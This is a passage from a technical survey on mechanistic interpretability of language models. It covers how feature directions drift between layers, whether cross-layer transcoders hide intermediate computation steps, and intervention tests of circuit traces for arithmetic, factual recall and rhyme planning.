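All the vectors have length 1, so the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, the researchers search three dictionaries, one trained on the stream before the layer, one on the MLP output and one on the attention output. The highest cosine similarities suggest where the feature came from.

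| Match in the earlier stream | Match in the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Weak | Carried over |
| Close | Close | Carried over and modified |
| Weak | Close | Created in this layer |
| Weak | Weak | Unexplained |

In Gemma 2 2B, the features' origins were least clear up to about layer 5. After layer 18, fewer features seemed to come from the MLP block and more from the earlier stream alone. Balcells and colleagues found high turnover in GPT-2's later layers, which seems to contradict this, but the two studies used different models, SAEs and matching criteria. Balcells and colleagues required a correlation of 0.95, which is strict, while Laptev and colleagues only required the best match to be active on the same token.

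To test for a causal link, Laptev and colleagues removed a feature's best match from the model's internal state and checked whether the feature switched off. This worked better than removing one of the five closest matches at random. Part of the effect follows from geometry, because if two write vectors point in nearly the same direction, the skip connection carries the deletion forward into the signal the SAE uses to detect the second feature. The result confirms that the two features share content, but it doesn't show that a block computed one from the other.

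The researchers link the matches from layer to layer into what they call a flow graph. They used these graphs to keep advanced physics out of the model's continuation of a sentence about theoretical physics. Weakening related features at several layers worked better than weakening only the ten starting features, and it depended less on choosing the right strength. Strengthening a theme in the same way made it more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

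### Concept directions that turn a long way

Without using a dictionary, Henry measured directions for 17 concepts, such as sarcasm, urgency and negation, in 29 models. For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of sentences, one expressing the concept and one not. The concept's direction at a layer is the difference between the two groups' average final-token vectors, rescaled to length 1.

Henry then divided each model's depth into regions, each around a peak in how well the two groups separate, and compared the direction at the start of each region with the direction at its end. The average cosine between them was 0.285 (an angle of about 73 degrees) over 493 combinations of concept and model. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5 percent of cases.

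Random error in the estimated directions would also lower the cosine. To measure this, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970. But this check used the layers where the concept was clearest, and directions are noisier at the start of a region. The concept probably turned somewhat less than 0.285 suggests, although noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

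The figure also depends on where Henry drew the boundaries between regions. Directions turned more across longer regions, so dividing the layers differently would change the average. Henry also ignores the sign of the cosine, so a direction that reversed completely would count as unchanged.

Removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between the two groups of sentences by 66.3 percent on average, compared with 0.07 percent for random directions, so the directions do matter to the models' representations. Henry also proposed that a direction becomes more useful once it has finished turning, but the gain seems to come from using a later layer instead. Directions from just after a region suppressed the concept better than those from the region's peak in 69.2 percent of cases, but they beat directions from other layers at a similar depth only 53.3 percent of the time, which is no better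 than chance.

Studies that report "rotation" don't all measure the same thing. *Representations in Motion* (2026) compares a control direction with an experimental one at each layer, then reports how far the cosine between them falls from early to late layers. That cosine can fall even if one of the two directions stays the same across layers.

### A turn that many concepts share

Some of the change in a concept vector's direction between layers is unrelated to the concept. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed vectors for 201 mathematical concepts in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The cosine between a concept's vectors at adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90, a turn of about 27 degrees. Gangloff also built pseudo-concepts from randomly chosen texts, and their vectors turned by the same amount. A turn of this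 size is therefore normal in these models and doesn't need to be explained by the concept's meaning.

Much of this movement is also the same for different concepts. Gangloff fitted one orthogonal map between two layers using three quarters of the concepts, then used it to predict the vectors of the rest. For layers four apart, the predictions had cosines of 0.79 to 0.91 with the true vectors, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 when the vectors were left unchanged. The vectors at every layer came from the same texts, so shared sampling errors may make the map look more accurate than it is.

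Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained nine 12-layer models with 125 million parameters, five of which were usable. For each pair of adjacent layers, Oskin took about 250,000 stream vectors from ordinary text and found the rotation that best aligned the two layers, without fitting it to the concepts. Applied to the concept directions, this rotation had an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Assuming that the directions did not change gave 0.76. The concept directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer.

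Blocks can rotate the stream even though they only add to it. Suppose the best linear description of a layer's update to a vector h is Ah, so the stream becomes h + Ah. In two dimensions, if A adds (0, 0.2) to the vector (1, 0) and (−0.2, 0) to the vector (0, 1), they become (1, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1). Both have turned about 11 degrees in the same direction and become slightly longer. If A instead lengthened only the first coordinate, (1, 1) and (1, −1) would turn in opposite directions, so there would be no common rotation.

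The common turn may not serve any purpose. A random matrix scores 0.706 on a scale of how strongly a matrix turns vectors instead of stretching them, and A scored 0.675 to 0.687 in Oskin's models. A layer's read and write matrices are separate, so their combined effect need not be a pure stretch. In the study of how many components a prediction needs, Oskin also found that a rotation accounted for most of what any fixed map could explain about a layer's update in two models. The first layer was an exception, reshaping the stream three to five times as much as any later layer.

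These results support the more efficient cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues proposed, with one shared map for each pair of layers. But what such a map leaves out may matter a great deal to the model's prediction, even if it is small. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) approximates each layer's update with a function that treats every token separately. The approximation points in almost exactly the same direction as the full update, but the larger its error, the more the model's output changes when the approximation is used, with correlations that often exceed 0.7.

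### How small turns add up

A feature's direction can change little from one layer to the next and still end up far from where it started. Suppose the direction turns by an angle θ at each of n layers. If all the turns are in the same plane, the angles add, and the cosine between the first and last directions is cos(nθ). At ten degrees per layer, the direction has turned 90 degrees after nine layers, and the cosine is zero.

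If each turn is instead towards a new direction, perpendicular to all the earlier ones, it multiplies the cosine with the starting direction by cos θ, so after n layers the cosine is (cos θ)ⁿ. Nine turns of 10 degrees then leave a cosine of 0.87, a total angle of only about 29 degrees. Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so we would expect roughly this result if successive layers turned the stream in unrelated ways.

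| Layers crossed | 10° per layer, one plane | 10° per layer, unrelated | 29° per layer, one plane | 29° per layer, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.93 | −0.82 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 0.87 | −0.16 | 0.30 |

The last column uses the turn per layer that Oskin measured. At that rate, a feature's directions in neighbouring layers have a cosine of 0.87, so a researcher could reasonably match them, but one who compared layers nine apart would find a cosine of 0.30 and conclude that the direction had turned a long way. The 0.30 is close to Henry's average of 0.285, partly by luck, since Henry's regions vary in length and the models differ. The cosine of 0.51 after five layers also fits the distance over which Balagansky and colleagues' matches kept their meaning.

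With a cosine of about 0.89 per layer, four turns in one plane would give a cosine of −0.32, and four unrelated turns would give 0.63. Gangloff measured cosines between 0.58 and 0.79, which are much closer to the second value. Successive turns seem to be mostly unrelated, so drift builds up more slowly than adding the angles would suggest.

Flow graphs link each feature to its closest match one layer away, so every link in a chain can have a high cosine similarity even when the first and last features have little in common. A researcher who wants to treat the whole chain as one concept should also compare those two features directly, after correcting for the shared rotation.

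### Turning a vector or adding to it

The cosine can be low even when the original vector is still present. Suppose a block writes "Texas" as (1, 0, 0). If later blocks cancel that vector and write (0, 1, 0) in its place, a feature with the read vector (1, 0, 0) can no longer detect "Texas". If they instead keep the original and add (0, 2, 0) for facts associated with Texas, the sum is (1, 2, 0). Its cosine with the original is only 0.45, but its dot product with the read vector is still 1.

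Henry's method can't tell whether a concept's direction turned or its original vector persisted while later blocks added to it. A difference between two averages includes everything that later blocks add in response to a concept, and rescaling it to length 1 hides whether the original part is still there. A cosine of 0.285 could mean that the concept turned by 73 degrees, or that the original vector is unchanged and later blocks added a perpendicular vector about 3.4 times as long. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by measuring how much of the later vector lies along the earlier direction, without rescaling either vector.

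For circuit tracing, whether the original survives or is cancelled by later blocks matters more than the angle. If it survives, an edge from layer 10 to layer 20 can represent a direct connection. If later blocks cancelled it, the trace also includes those blocks, and the total effect on the target is small.

Oskin tested whether the model forms its final answer by rotating its existing state or by adding new content. Between layers 8 and 11, the best-fitting rotation explained only 0.38 of the change in the residual stream. About 64 percent of the content at the end was new, in the sense that no rotation of the earlier state could account for it. The stream also grew 1.74 times longer, which rotation alone cannot cause. To check the method, Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers, and the fit recovered it perfectly.

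The predicted token also became the logit lens's lasting top choice late, at layer 9.2 on average and only at the last layer in 39 percent of cases. Nearly all of its score came from the last few MLP blocks.

This doesn't conflict with the R² of 0.93, which describes how a set of concept directions moves between neighbouring layers, whereas the 0.38 describes whole stream vectors over a longer span of layers. The concept directions turn together, mostly in a part of the space that the unembedding ignores, and the model adds the answer separately. A model can therefore hold one vector that represents Texas internally and another that makes it say "Texas". Both may be present at once, so it would be a mistake to treat the second as a rotated copy of the first.

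### Why concepts might stay away from the output directions

Oskin also gives a reason for keeping the two apart. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, called values, from several token positions. If those values already contained predictions of the next word, averaging would blend the predictions for different positions. Mixing information in directions that the unembedding ignores avoids this, an effect Oskin calls insulation.

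To test the idea, Oskin rotated each head's values slightly towards the output directions, let attention average them as usual, and compared the increase in the model's prediction error with the increase from a random rotation of the same size. The rotation towards the output increased the error 64 times as much as the random one did at 10 degrees, and 84 times as much at 20 degrees. Oskin then repeated the test without the averaging, so that each position kept its own rotated value. The ratios fell to 1.05 and 1.14, which suggests that the averaging causes the extra error.

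The ratios are this large partly because a small random rotation does so little harm. At 40 degrees, the random rotation was damaging too, and the ratio fell to 16. The result is also specific to attention. Through most of the network, MLP blocks write just as far from the output directions as attention does, even though they don't mix positions. Oskin suggests that they write there because the information they work with is already there, but the experiment doesn't test this.

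Models can also learn to do without the separation. Oskin trained fifteen more models with a penalty that pushed every layer towards the output directions, and the six usable ones predicted text almost as well as the originals. But their MLP blocks made unusually large contributions that attention almost completely cancelled. The number of dimensions they effectively used in the first half of the network fell from about 25 to 14. Insulation therefore seems to be unnecessary, though it is a convenient arrangement that training tends to find. All these experiments used one small architecture, so larger models may behave differently.

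### When a rotation is part of the computation

Some rotations do carry out a step of a calculation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

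The model stores the character count as a position on a twisting curve, not as the length of a single vector. The average stream vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form this curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of its variation. Ten dictionary features each cover a stretch of the curve, with about two active at a time. The model represents the widths of earlier lines on another curve.

Certain attention heads compare the two curves. A head multiplies the current token's vector by its query matrix and an earlier token's vector by its key matrix, and the dot product of the results determines how much attention the earlier token gets. In these heads, the matrices turn one curve so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly larger than i. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full.

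A simplified version in two dimensions shows why this works. Put the count i on a circle at angle iα and the width k at angle kα. If the head turns the counts by a further angle εα, the dot product is

cos((k − i − ε)α)

The head responds most strongly when k − i = ε, meaning exactly ε characters remain. With ε = 5, this happens five characters before the limit, whether the line is 40 or 100 characters wide. It couldn't happen if the count were stored along a single direction, because linear maps could only rescale the count and the line width, and their product would keep rising as the count grew.

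The first head that Gurnee and colleagues examined gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so one such head isn't enough to distinguish all the values in the relevant range. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes them all.

Interventions show that the model uses the character count. Removing the dimensions that hold the count greatly worsened the model's predictions of line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. On one prompt, replacing the representation of 42 characters with the average for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. The evidence for the rotation itself comes mainly from the heads' weights and from how their attention changes as the line fills up.

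Unlike the drift between layers, this rotation happens inside the head's comparison and doesn't rotate anything in the residual stream. It is also more than a change of coordinates. Fitting a rotation to line up the two curves, then treating matching points as the same feature, would discard the offset the model uses to determine how much room is left. The edges of an ordinary attribution graph don't show this step because the graph holds attention patterns fixed. Gurnee and colleagues found it by also tracing which pairs of features produced the heads' attention scores.

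## Whether features that span layers hide intermediate steps

The design of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) may cause an attribution graph to lose a step of the model's computation, as freezing attention can. A CLT feature at an early layer can write to every later layer, so one "Copenhagen" node can replace seven. But an early feature can also write the result of a calculation that the model finishes several layers later, in which case the graph would show two of the model's steps as one.

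*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates that features that span layers can hide intermediate steps in a small network that the researchers built by hand. They also argue that the usual training loss encourages this, and offer what they call preliminary evidence from language models.

### A two-step network with a one-step explanation

The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c also differs from d. There are two MLP blocks with a skip connection and no attention. The first block has four neurons:

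e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU is the function that turns negative values into zero. The second block has a single neuron, which reads the other four:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 because a is larger than b, and h = 1 because d is larger than c. Both f and g are ReLU(−3) = 0. The second block computes i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, so the answer is true. If we change d to −1, h falls to zero, the sum is 1, and i = 0.

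The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed the output of both blocks perfectly. Its second-layer features were never active, and eight first-layer features produced the whole reconstruction. Four of them correspond to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and they write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detect matching pairs and cancel incorrect contributions.

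A simplified version of one feature shows how this is possible. Its reading is (a − b − c + d)/4, and its threshold is 0.75. On the input above, the reading is 1. Changing the sign of any one of a, b, c or d lowers it to 0.5, so the feature is active on this input and no other. One write vector adds 1 to both e and h in the first block's output, and another adds 1 to i in the second block's output. In the graph, the answer depends directly on a, b, c and d, with no edge from e or h to i.

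The CLT and the real network respond differently to an intervention. If we stop the second block from reading e and h, the real network computes i = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, but the CLT still gives i = 1 because its output doesn't depend on e or h. The researchers also trained per-layer transcoders on the same data, which reconstructed everything too, but their second-layer features read only from e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

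### Why training rewards the shortcut

Both explanations reconstruct the outputs perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty can favour one over the other. Each active feature adds a penalty of λ · tanh(c · length · activation), where c is a constant and length is the norm of the feature's concatenated write vectors. For simplicity, we set c and the activation to 1.

The shortcut feature's write vectors have length √2 in the first block (1 for e and 1 for h) and 1 in the second. Joined together, they have length √3, which gives a penalty of about 0.94λ. The penalty would be about 0.89λ if the feature didn't write the final answer, so writing it adds only 0.05λ. A separate second-layer feature for the answer would add 0.76λ, about 15 times as much. With one feature each for e, h and i, the total penalty would be 2.28λ.

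Olah (2025) explains in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* why per-layer transcoders are less prone to this problem. Each one replaces a single block using only one nonlinear step. Olah compares this to sorting. There are many sorting algorithms, but if two of them must have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. A CLT also has to match every block's output, but it doesn't have to compute the later outputs from the earlier ones.

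A CLT is limited in how much it can skip, because each feature's value before thresholding is only a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Ameisen and colleagues show that, for addition, a feature active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. XOR has the same problem, which is why the toy CLT used a separate feature for each input that makes XOR true.

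This shortcut needs many more features for larger problems. A network could check that ten pairs all differ with 21 neurons, two for each pair and one for the answer. A lookup table with one feature for each true input would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 features. But the sparsity penalty counts only active features, and just one of the 1,024 would be active at a time. The size of the dictionary, rather than the sparsity penalty, therefore limits how many of these shortcuts it can hold.

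CLTs do preserve some intermediate steps in real models. In the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which lie between the features for the two numbers and the features for their sum. But seeing several steps in a graph doesn't guarantee that they are the model's own, and these may not be. Kantamneni and co-workers present evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. The multi-organisation replication that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced cites this as a case where transcoders "shatter" a geometric structure into lookup entries.

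### Does the mechanism matter if the answer is right?

In the toy model, the CLT makes no mistakes on the 16 valid inputs, which the researchers used for both training and testing, but its shortcut can fail on other inputs. This addresses the objection that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Suppose a = 1.5, b = −1 and c = d = 1. The real network computes e = 1.5 and i = 0.5. The simplified feature reads (1.5 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0.625, which is below its threshold. The features for the other three true inputs are also inactive, so the lookup table gives i = 0. A feature that reads e, f, g and h could still give 0.5.

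The researchers agree that a faithful explanation should hold up on new inputs, but they don't think this is enough. Adding up y copies of x gives the same answer as the multiplication method taught in school for every pair of whole numbers, but the intermediate steps are different. This matters for circuit tracing because a graph is also supposed to predict the effect of changing the model's internal state. In the toy network, the CLT wrongly predicts the effect of blocking e and h, even on an input from its training set.

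Tracing is meant to find out which method a network uses, and this network solves the task in two steps. The CLT's one-step account is therefore wrong about this network, even though it describes a valid way to solve the task that a single MLP block could have computed.

### When merging is right

Merging is the better description when a model only strengthens "Copenhagen" from one layer to the next. But in the per-layer graph from Ameisen and colleagues' example, the "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature, and the "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features then kept reinforcing one another. The CLT graph doesn't show these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the interactions also occur in the underlying model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

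The same ambiguity affects interventions. Suppose we activate the toy shortcut feature on an input where both pairs match, by adding its write vectors to the real network at both blocks. The first addition sets e and h to 1, which makes the second block compute i = 1 by itself. The second addition then raises i to 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn about this double counting and avoid it by fixing the outputs of the MLP blocks within the chosen range of layers at precomputed values, so that the blocks cannot respond to the change.

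The unfaithful-circuits paper proposes distinguishing merging from skipping by comparing the directions along which blocks write. If an earlier block's direction is roughly perpendicular to a later block's, the paper takes this as clear evidence that the earlier block computed a separate intermediate feature. The toy network easily meets this criterion, since e, f, g, h and i each have their own direction.

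In a language model, this cosine test is less reliable than it sounds because a concept's direction drifts between layers. A low cosine similarity may mean that a later block rewrote the same concept in a new direction.

The researchers also suggest a causal test, cutting the connection between the two layers and checking whether the behaviour survives. It should survive if the blocks compute parts of one feature in parallel, but not if the later block depends on the earlier one's result. But a block that amplifies "Copenhagen" also depends on an earlier block having produced it, so this test alone would classify amplification as a separate step. It helps to add the criterion behind crosscoders, which treat two directions as one feature if they are active on the same inputs.

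| What the later block does | Direction it writes | If it can't read the earlier write | Active on the same inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes part of the same feature in parallel | Similar | Little changes | Yes |
| Amplifies the feature | Similar | Its contribution shrinks or disappears | Yes |
| Rewrites the concept in a new direction | Different | Its contribution shrinks or disappears | Yes |
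| Computes a new feature | Different | Its contribution shrinks or disappears | Usually not |

Only the last row clearly calls for two nodes. In the toy network, e and i are each active on four inputs but have only two in common, so merging them would lose a real distinction. Whether to merge the features in the third row depends on the purpose of the graph, because the concept is the same but the later block had to translate it.

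### Evidence from language models

If CLTs tend to take shortcuts, their early layers should have a disproportionate share of the active features. The researchers tested this by training a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, each with 10,000 features per layer and tuned to have about 12 to 15 active features per layer. They trained the per-layer transcoders jointly to match the CLT's training procedure. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had a similar number in every layer.

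This comparison isolates the effect of letting features write to later layers, but it doesn't show whether that effect is good or bad. Harmless merging would also shift activity towards the early layers. If a concept appears at layer 0 and lasts to layer 11, a CLT can represent it with one active feature at layer 0, while per-layer transcoders may need one at every layer.

The researchers also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, including memorised passages, sentences they wrote and text from the internet. For each graph, they added up the positive edges from each layer's features and calculated what share came from the first n layers. With the per-layer transcoders, the share grew roughly in proportion to depth. With the CLT, almost all of it came from layers 0 and 1. Merging could again explain part of this. The two dictionaries also came from different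 groups (the CLT from Hanna and Piotrowski, the per-layer transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope project), so they differ in more than their design.

A case study tests more directly whether a step is missing. The researchers asked how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", which comes from the MIT licence, a standard text included with a lot of software.

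In the per-layer transcoder graph, two groups of late features together favour "sell". One promotes any form of the word, such as "sold" or "selling", and the other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The researchers interpreted this as general grammar with a small memorised correction for the licence. In the CLT graph, they found no counterpart to the present-tense group. The main features connected mostly to features at layers 0 and 1 that either identified single tokens or were always active. Judging by that graph, the model seems to have simply memorised the text.

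To test whether the present-tense features were real, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected places in 11 of the first 20 and none of the others. Steering against the features made the model continue the licence with "selling" instead of "sell". The same steering shifted the model's predictions towards participles in a licence the researchers had made up, which the model couldn't have memorised.

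The test on new prompts is good evidence that these features are not specific to the licence, so a CLT shouldn't absorb them into a licence-specific feature. The steering result is weaker evidence because the two features are at layers 22 and 25 of a 26-layer model, where a write vector affects the output almost directly. Subtracting a vector that promotes present-tense verbs would probably make "selling" more likely whether or not the model normally relied on that vector to predict "sell".

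The researchers say they can't be sure which graph is right. The model may really use a lookup, in which case the grammatical step is an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. The CLT may also have missed these features for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. They also noticed that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences in general, which they can't yet explain, so the licence may be an unusually hard test.

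The same concern applies to the direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" in the CLT graph of the Dallas prompt. The edge could reflect a fact the model has memorised or a shortcut the CLT learned in training. The "California" swap supports the path through "Texas", but we can't tell from it whether the direct edge is real.

### Per-layer transcoders can invent steps too

Olah gives an example in which a single-layer transcoder memorizes a data point that the layer it imitates does not. The layer takes the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons per input. When trained on ordinary random data, the transcoder recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5 percent of the training data copies of one point, p, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that was active on p and output p, although the layer treats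 p no differently from any other point.

This lowers the sparsity penalty, because one active feature replaces three. Suppose the feature's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On p, this is 1, and the feature correctly writes 1 in all three positions. If we lower x₂ to 0.9, the real layer's output changes only in the second position, but the transcoder's output falls to 0.9 in all three. In Olah's experiments, how strongly such features formed depended on the product of how often the point was repeated and how heavily training penalised active features.

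Training data might repeat text like the MIT licence many times, so this effect could make a CLT's account of the licence look more like memorisation than it should, even without any skipping between layers. The effect also means that per-layer transcoders are not a safe standard for judging CLTs, so a researcher needs evidence from the original model if the two disagree.

Reconstruction and replacement scores don't settle whether a CLT hides intermediate steps. The toy CLT reconstructs every output perfectly, so there are no errors for these scores to measure. The better replacement scores that CLTs achieved in the multi-organisation replication therefore don't answer this objection. A more useful warning sign is a layer where important neurons are active but the CLT has few or no active features.

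### Changing how CLTs learn

The unfaithful-circuits researchers consider the most promising change to be summing the lengths of a feature's write vectors, instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. Four write vectors of length 1 have a joined length of √4 = 2 but a summed length of 4, so writing to more layers would be penalized more heavily. In an informal trial on CLTs for the Qwen 3 models, the change made little difference to how active features were spread across layers, and it made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

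The tanh may explain this result. With the same simplified constants as before, a feature with four write vectors incurs a penalty of λ tanh(2) ≈ 0.96λ under the usual formula and λ tanh(4) ≈ 1.00λ under the new one. Four separate features would incur 4λ tanh(1) ≈ 3.05λ. Because tanh levels off at 1, one feature that writes everywhere still incurs by far the smallest penalty. Applying the tanh to each layer's write vector separately and summing the results would remove this advantage, but it would also discourage the merging that CLTs are meant to do.

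Another proposal is to let each feature write only to its own layer and the next few. In an 80-layer model, limiting features to their own layer and the next five would cut the number of write matrices from 3,240 to 465, so training would take much less compute. This limit would prevent layer 0 from writing the final answer directly, but shortcuts within the window would remain possible, including the one in the toy network. The researchers also consider penalising uneven activity across layers, but they warn that this could make a CLT learn spurious features at layers where the model does very little.

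Olah suggests penalising differences in how the transcoder and the real block respond to small changes in their input. In the example with the repeated point, the real layer's second input affects only its second output, while the false memory feature links all three. Comparing the full Jacobians would reveal this but take too much computation. Instead, training can nudge the input in random directions and compare the two responses, which gives the same penalty on average. In Olah's toy problem, this removed the memory feature but slightly altered some of the genuine features.

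Olah tested only a single-layer transcoder, but the same penalty should discourage a CLT from skipping intermediate steps. In the worked example, raising e slightly raises i by the same amount in the real network. The CLT has no active second-layer features, so its response is zero, and the penalty would count the difference as an error.

Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian exactly. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, the Jacobian also reflects whatever else those neurons represent, and a transcoder shouldn't have to copy that. A transcoder might also learn spurious features that have large weights but are barely active, since these could correct the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty.

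Training could also reward features for following the model's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried a version of this with per-layer transcoders and got features that each combined a few neurons, with little loss in reconstruction accuracy. In a CLT, tying features to neurons at their own layer would make it harder for an early feature to replace a later block's computation.

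## What circuit traces have shown, and how well they predict interventions

Each step in an attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model until someone changes that model and compares the result with the graph's prediction. Researchers have run these tests for arithmetic, factual questions, poetry and grammar, and the results support some parts of the graphs much better than others.

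### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To label the features, they recorded when each one was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, a complete record that would be impossible for ordinary text. Using this record, they found mistakes in labels based on text examples alone. For example, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

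In the graph, one path handles last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths handle rough size, where features for "about 30" and "about 59" lead to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the last digit and the rough size determine the answer, because 95 is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

To test this, the researchers set the features in each group to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left most of the size path intact, including the feature for sums near 92. Suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. The two paths are therefore largely separate in the original model, as the graph predicted.

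The interventions confirm that a last-digit path exists, but they don't show what rule it follows when one of the two digits is suppressed. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which keeps the original tens digit and fits adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. With "ends in 9" suppressed, it answered 91, but the same rule would give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

A graph of one sum also doesn't explain how a model adds in general. The multi-organisation replication that Lindsey and colleagues introduced likens such graphs to execution traces, which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not x + y. Ameisen and colleagues partly addressed the general case by examining the fixed weights between features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. Most of the connections within this small set made sense, which was not true across all text.

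### Comparing years in GPT-2

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* traces a task that Michael Hanna and co-workers had partly explained in 2023. GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with two digits greater than 11. Hanna's team had found MLP neurons that together raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier ones.

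The Goodfire team trained a CLT, built a graph for this one prompt, and picked the features with the largest direct effects on the top ten answers. They then ran about 100 prompts with other starting years and measured how much each feature directly raised or lowered the score of every possible answer.

Many features promoted large numbers, but some of the most influential barely depended on the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. It lowered the scores of numbers below about 12 and raised those above, which fits the prompt the researchers used to select it. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promoted answers from about 10 to 30. The researchers suspect there are many more of these narrow features, each covering its own range. If so, the CLT's representation of the comparison is more like a lookup table than the neurons' representation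 is.

Another feature promotes even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrast, such as "cons" in "pros and cons". One fairly influential feature promotes small years, the opposite of what the task requires.

Goodfire's study shows that a CLT can find features related to a known mechanism from a single prompt, with much less work than the original analysis took. But Goodfire reported no interventions on these features, so the study doesn't show that GPT-2 relies on them. A simple test would be to suppress the parity feature and check whether odd years become more likely.

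### Intermediate facts and planned rhymes

In the Dallas graph, as in the addition graph, two paths meet near the output. Suppressing "Dallas" had barely affected the path for saying a capital. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "capital" instead, "say a capital" weakened but "Texas" was largely unchanged. They also replaced "Texas" with places other than California. The answer changed as expected, but places that are not US states required a stronger intervention, which suggests that their features fit the circuit less well.

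Another of their graphs is for a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the rhyming sound activated them, and they in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining features for rhyme and meaning only at the last word.

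To test whether this was a plan, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. This changed the probability of the final word only at the line break. The other positions serve as a control, showing that activating "green" at an arbitrary position doesn't force the model to say it. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the dictionary may have lacked the relevant features, or the model may not have planned.

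### Planning in models of different sizes

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* looks for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To count as planning, an internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that suit it (backward planning). Being able to predict a future word from the model's activations isn't enough, because a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future outputs but doesn't need to plan them.

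A simple case is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant". The two smallest models always produced "a". The largest model was right on more than 80 percent of the examples that needed "an", and in its graphs, features for the planned word activated features for saying "an".

The tests used a fixed rule to choose the planning features, whereas the earlier case studies used hand-made groups. A feature qualified if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either directly promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten text examples that activated it most strongly. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely on prompts where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely on prompts where it had been wrong, while multiplying randomly chosen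 features did not help. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the models are biased towards the more common article anyway.

To test whether the write vector of the "accountant" feature simply raises the score of "an" directly, the researchers repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which blocks indirect effects. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. This is good evidence for the path through the "say an" features.

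The method worked about as well for choosing between "is" and "are". For the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the interventions had little effect, mainly because the models had few planning features active.

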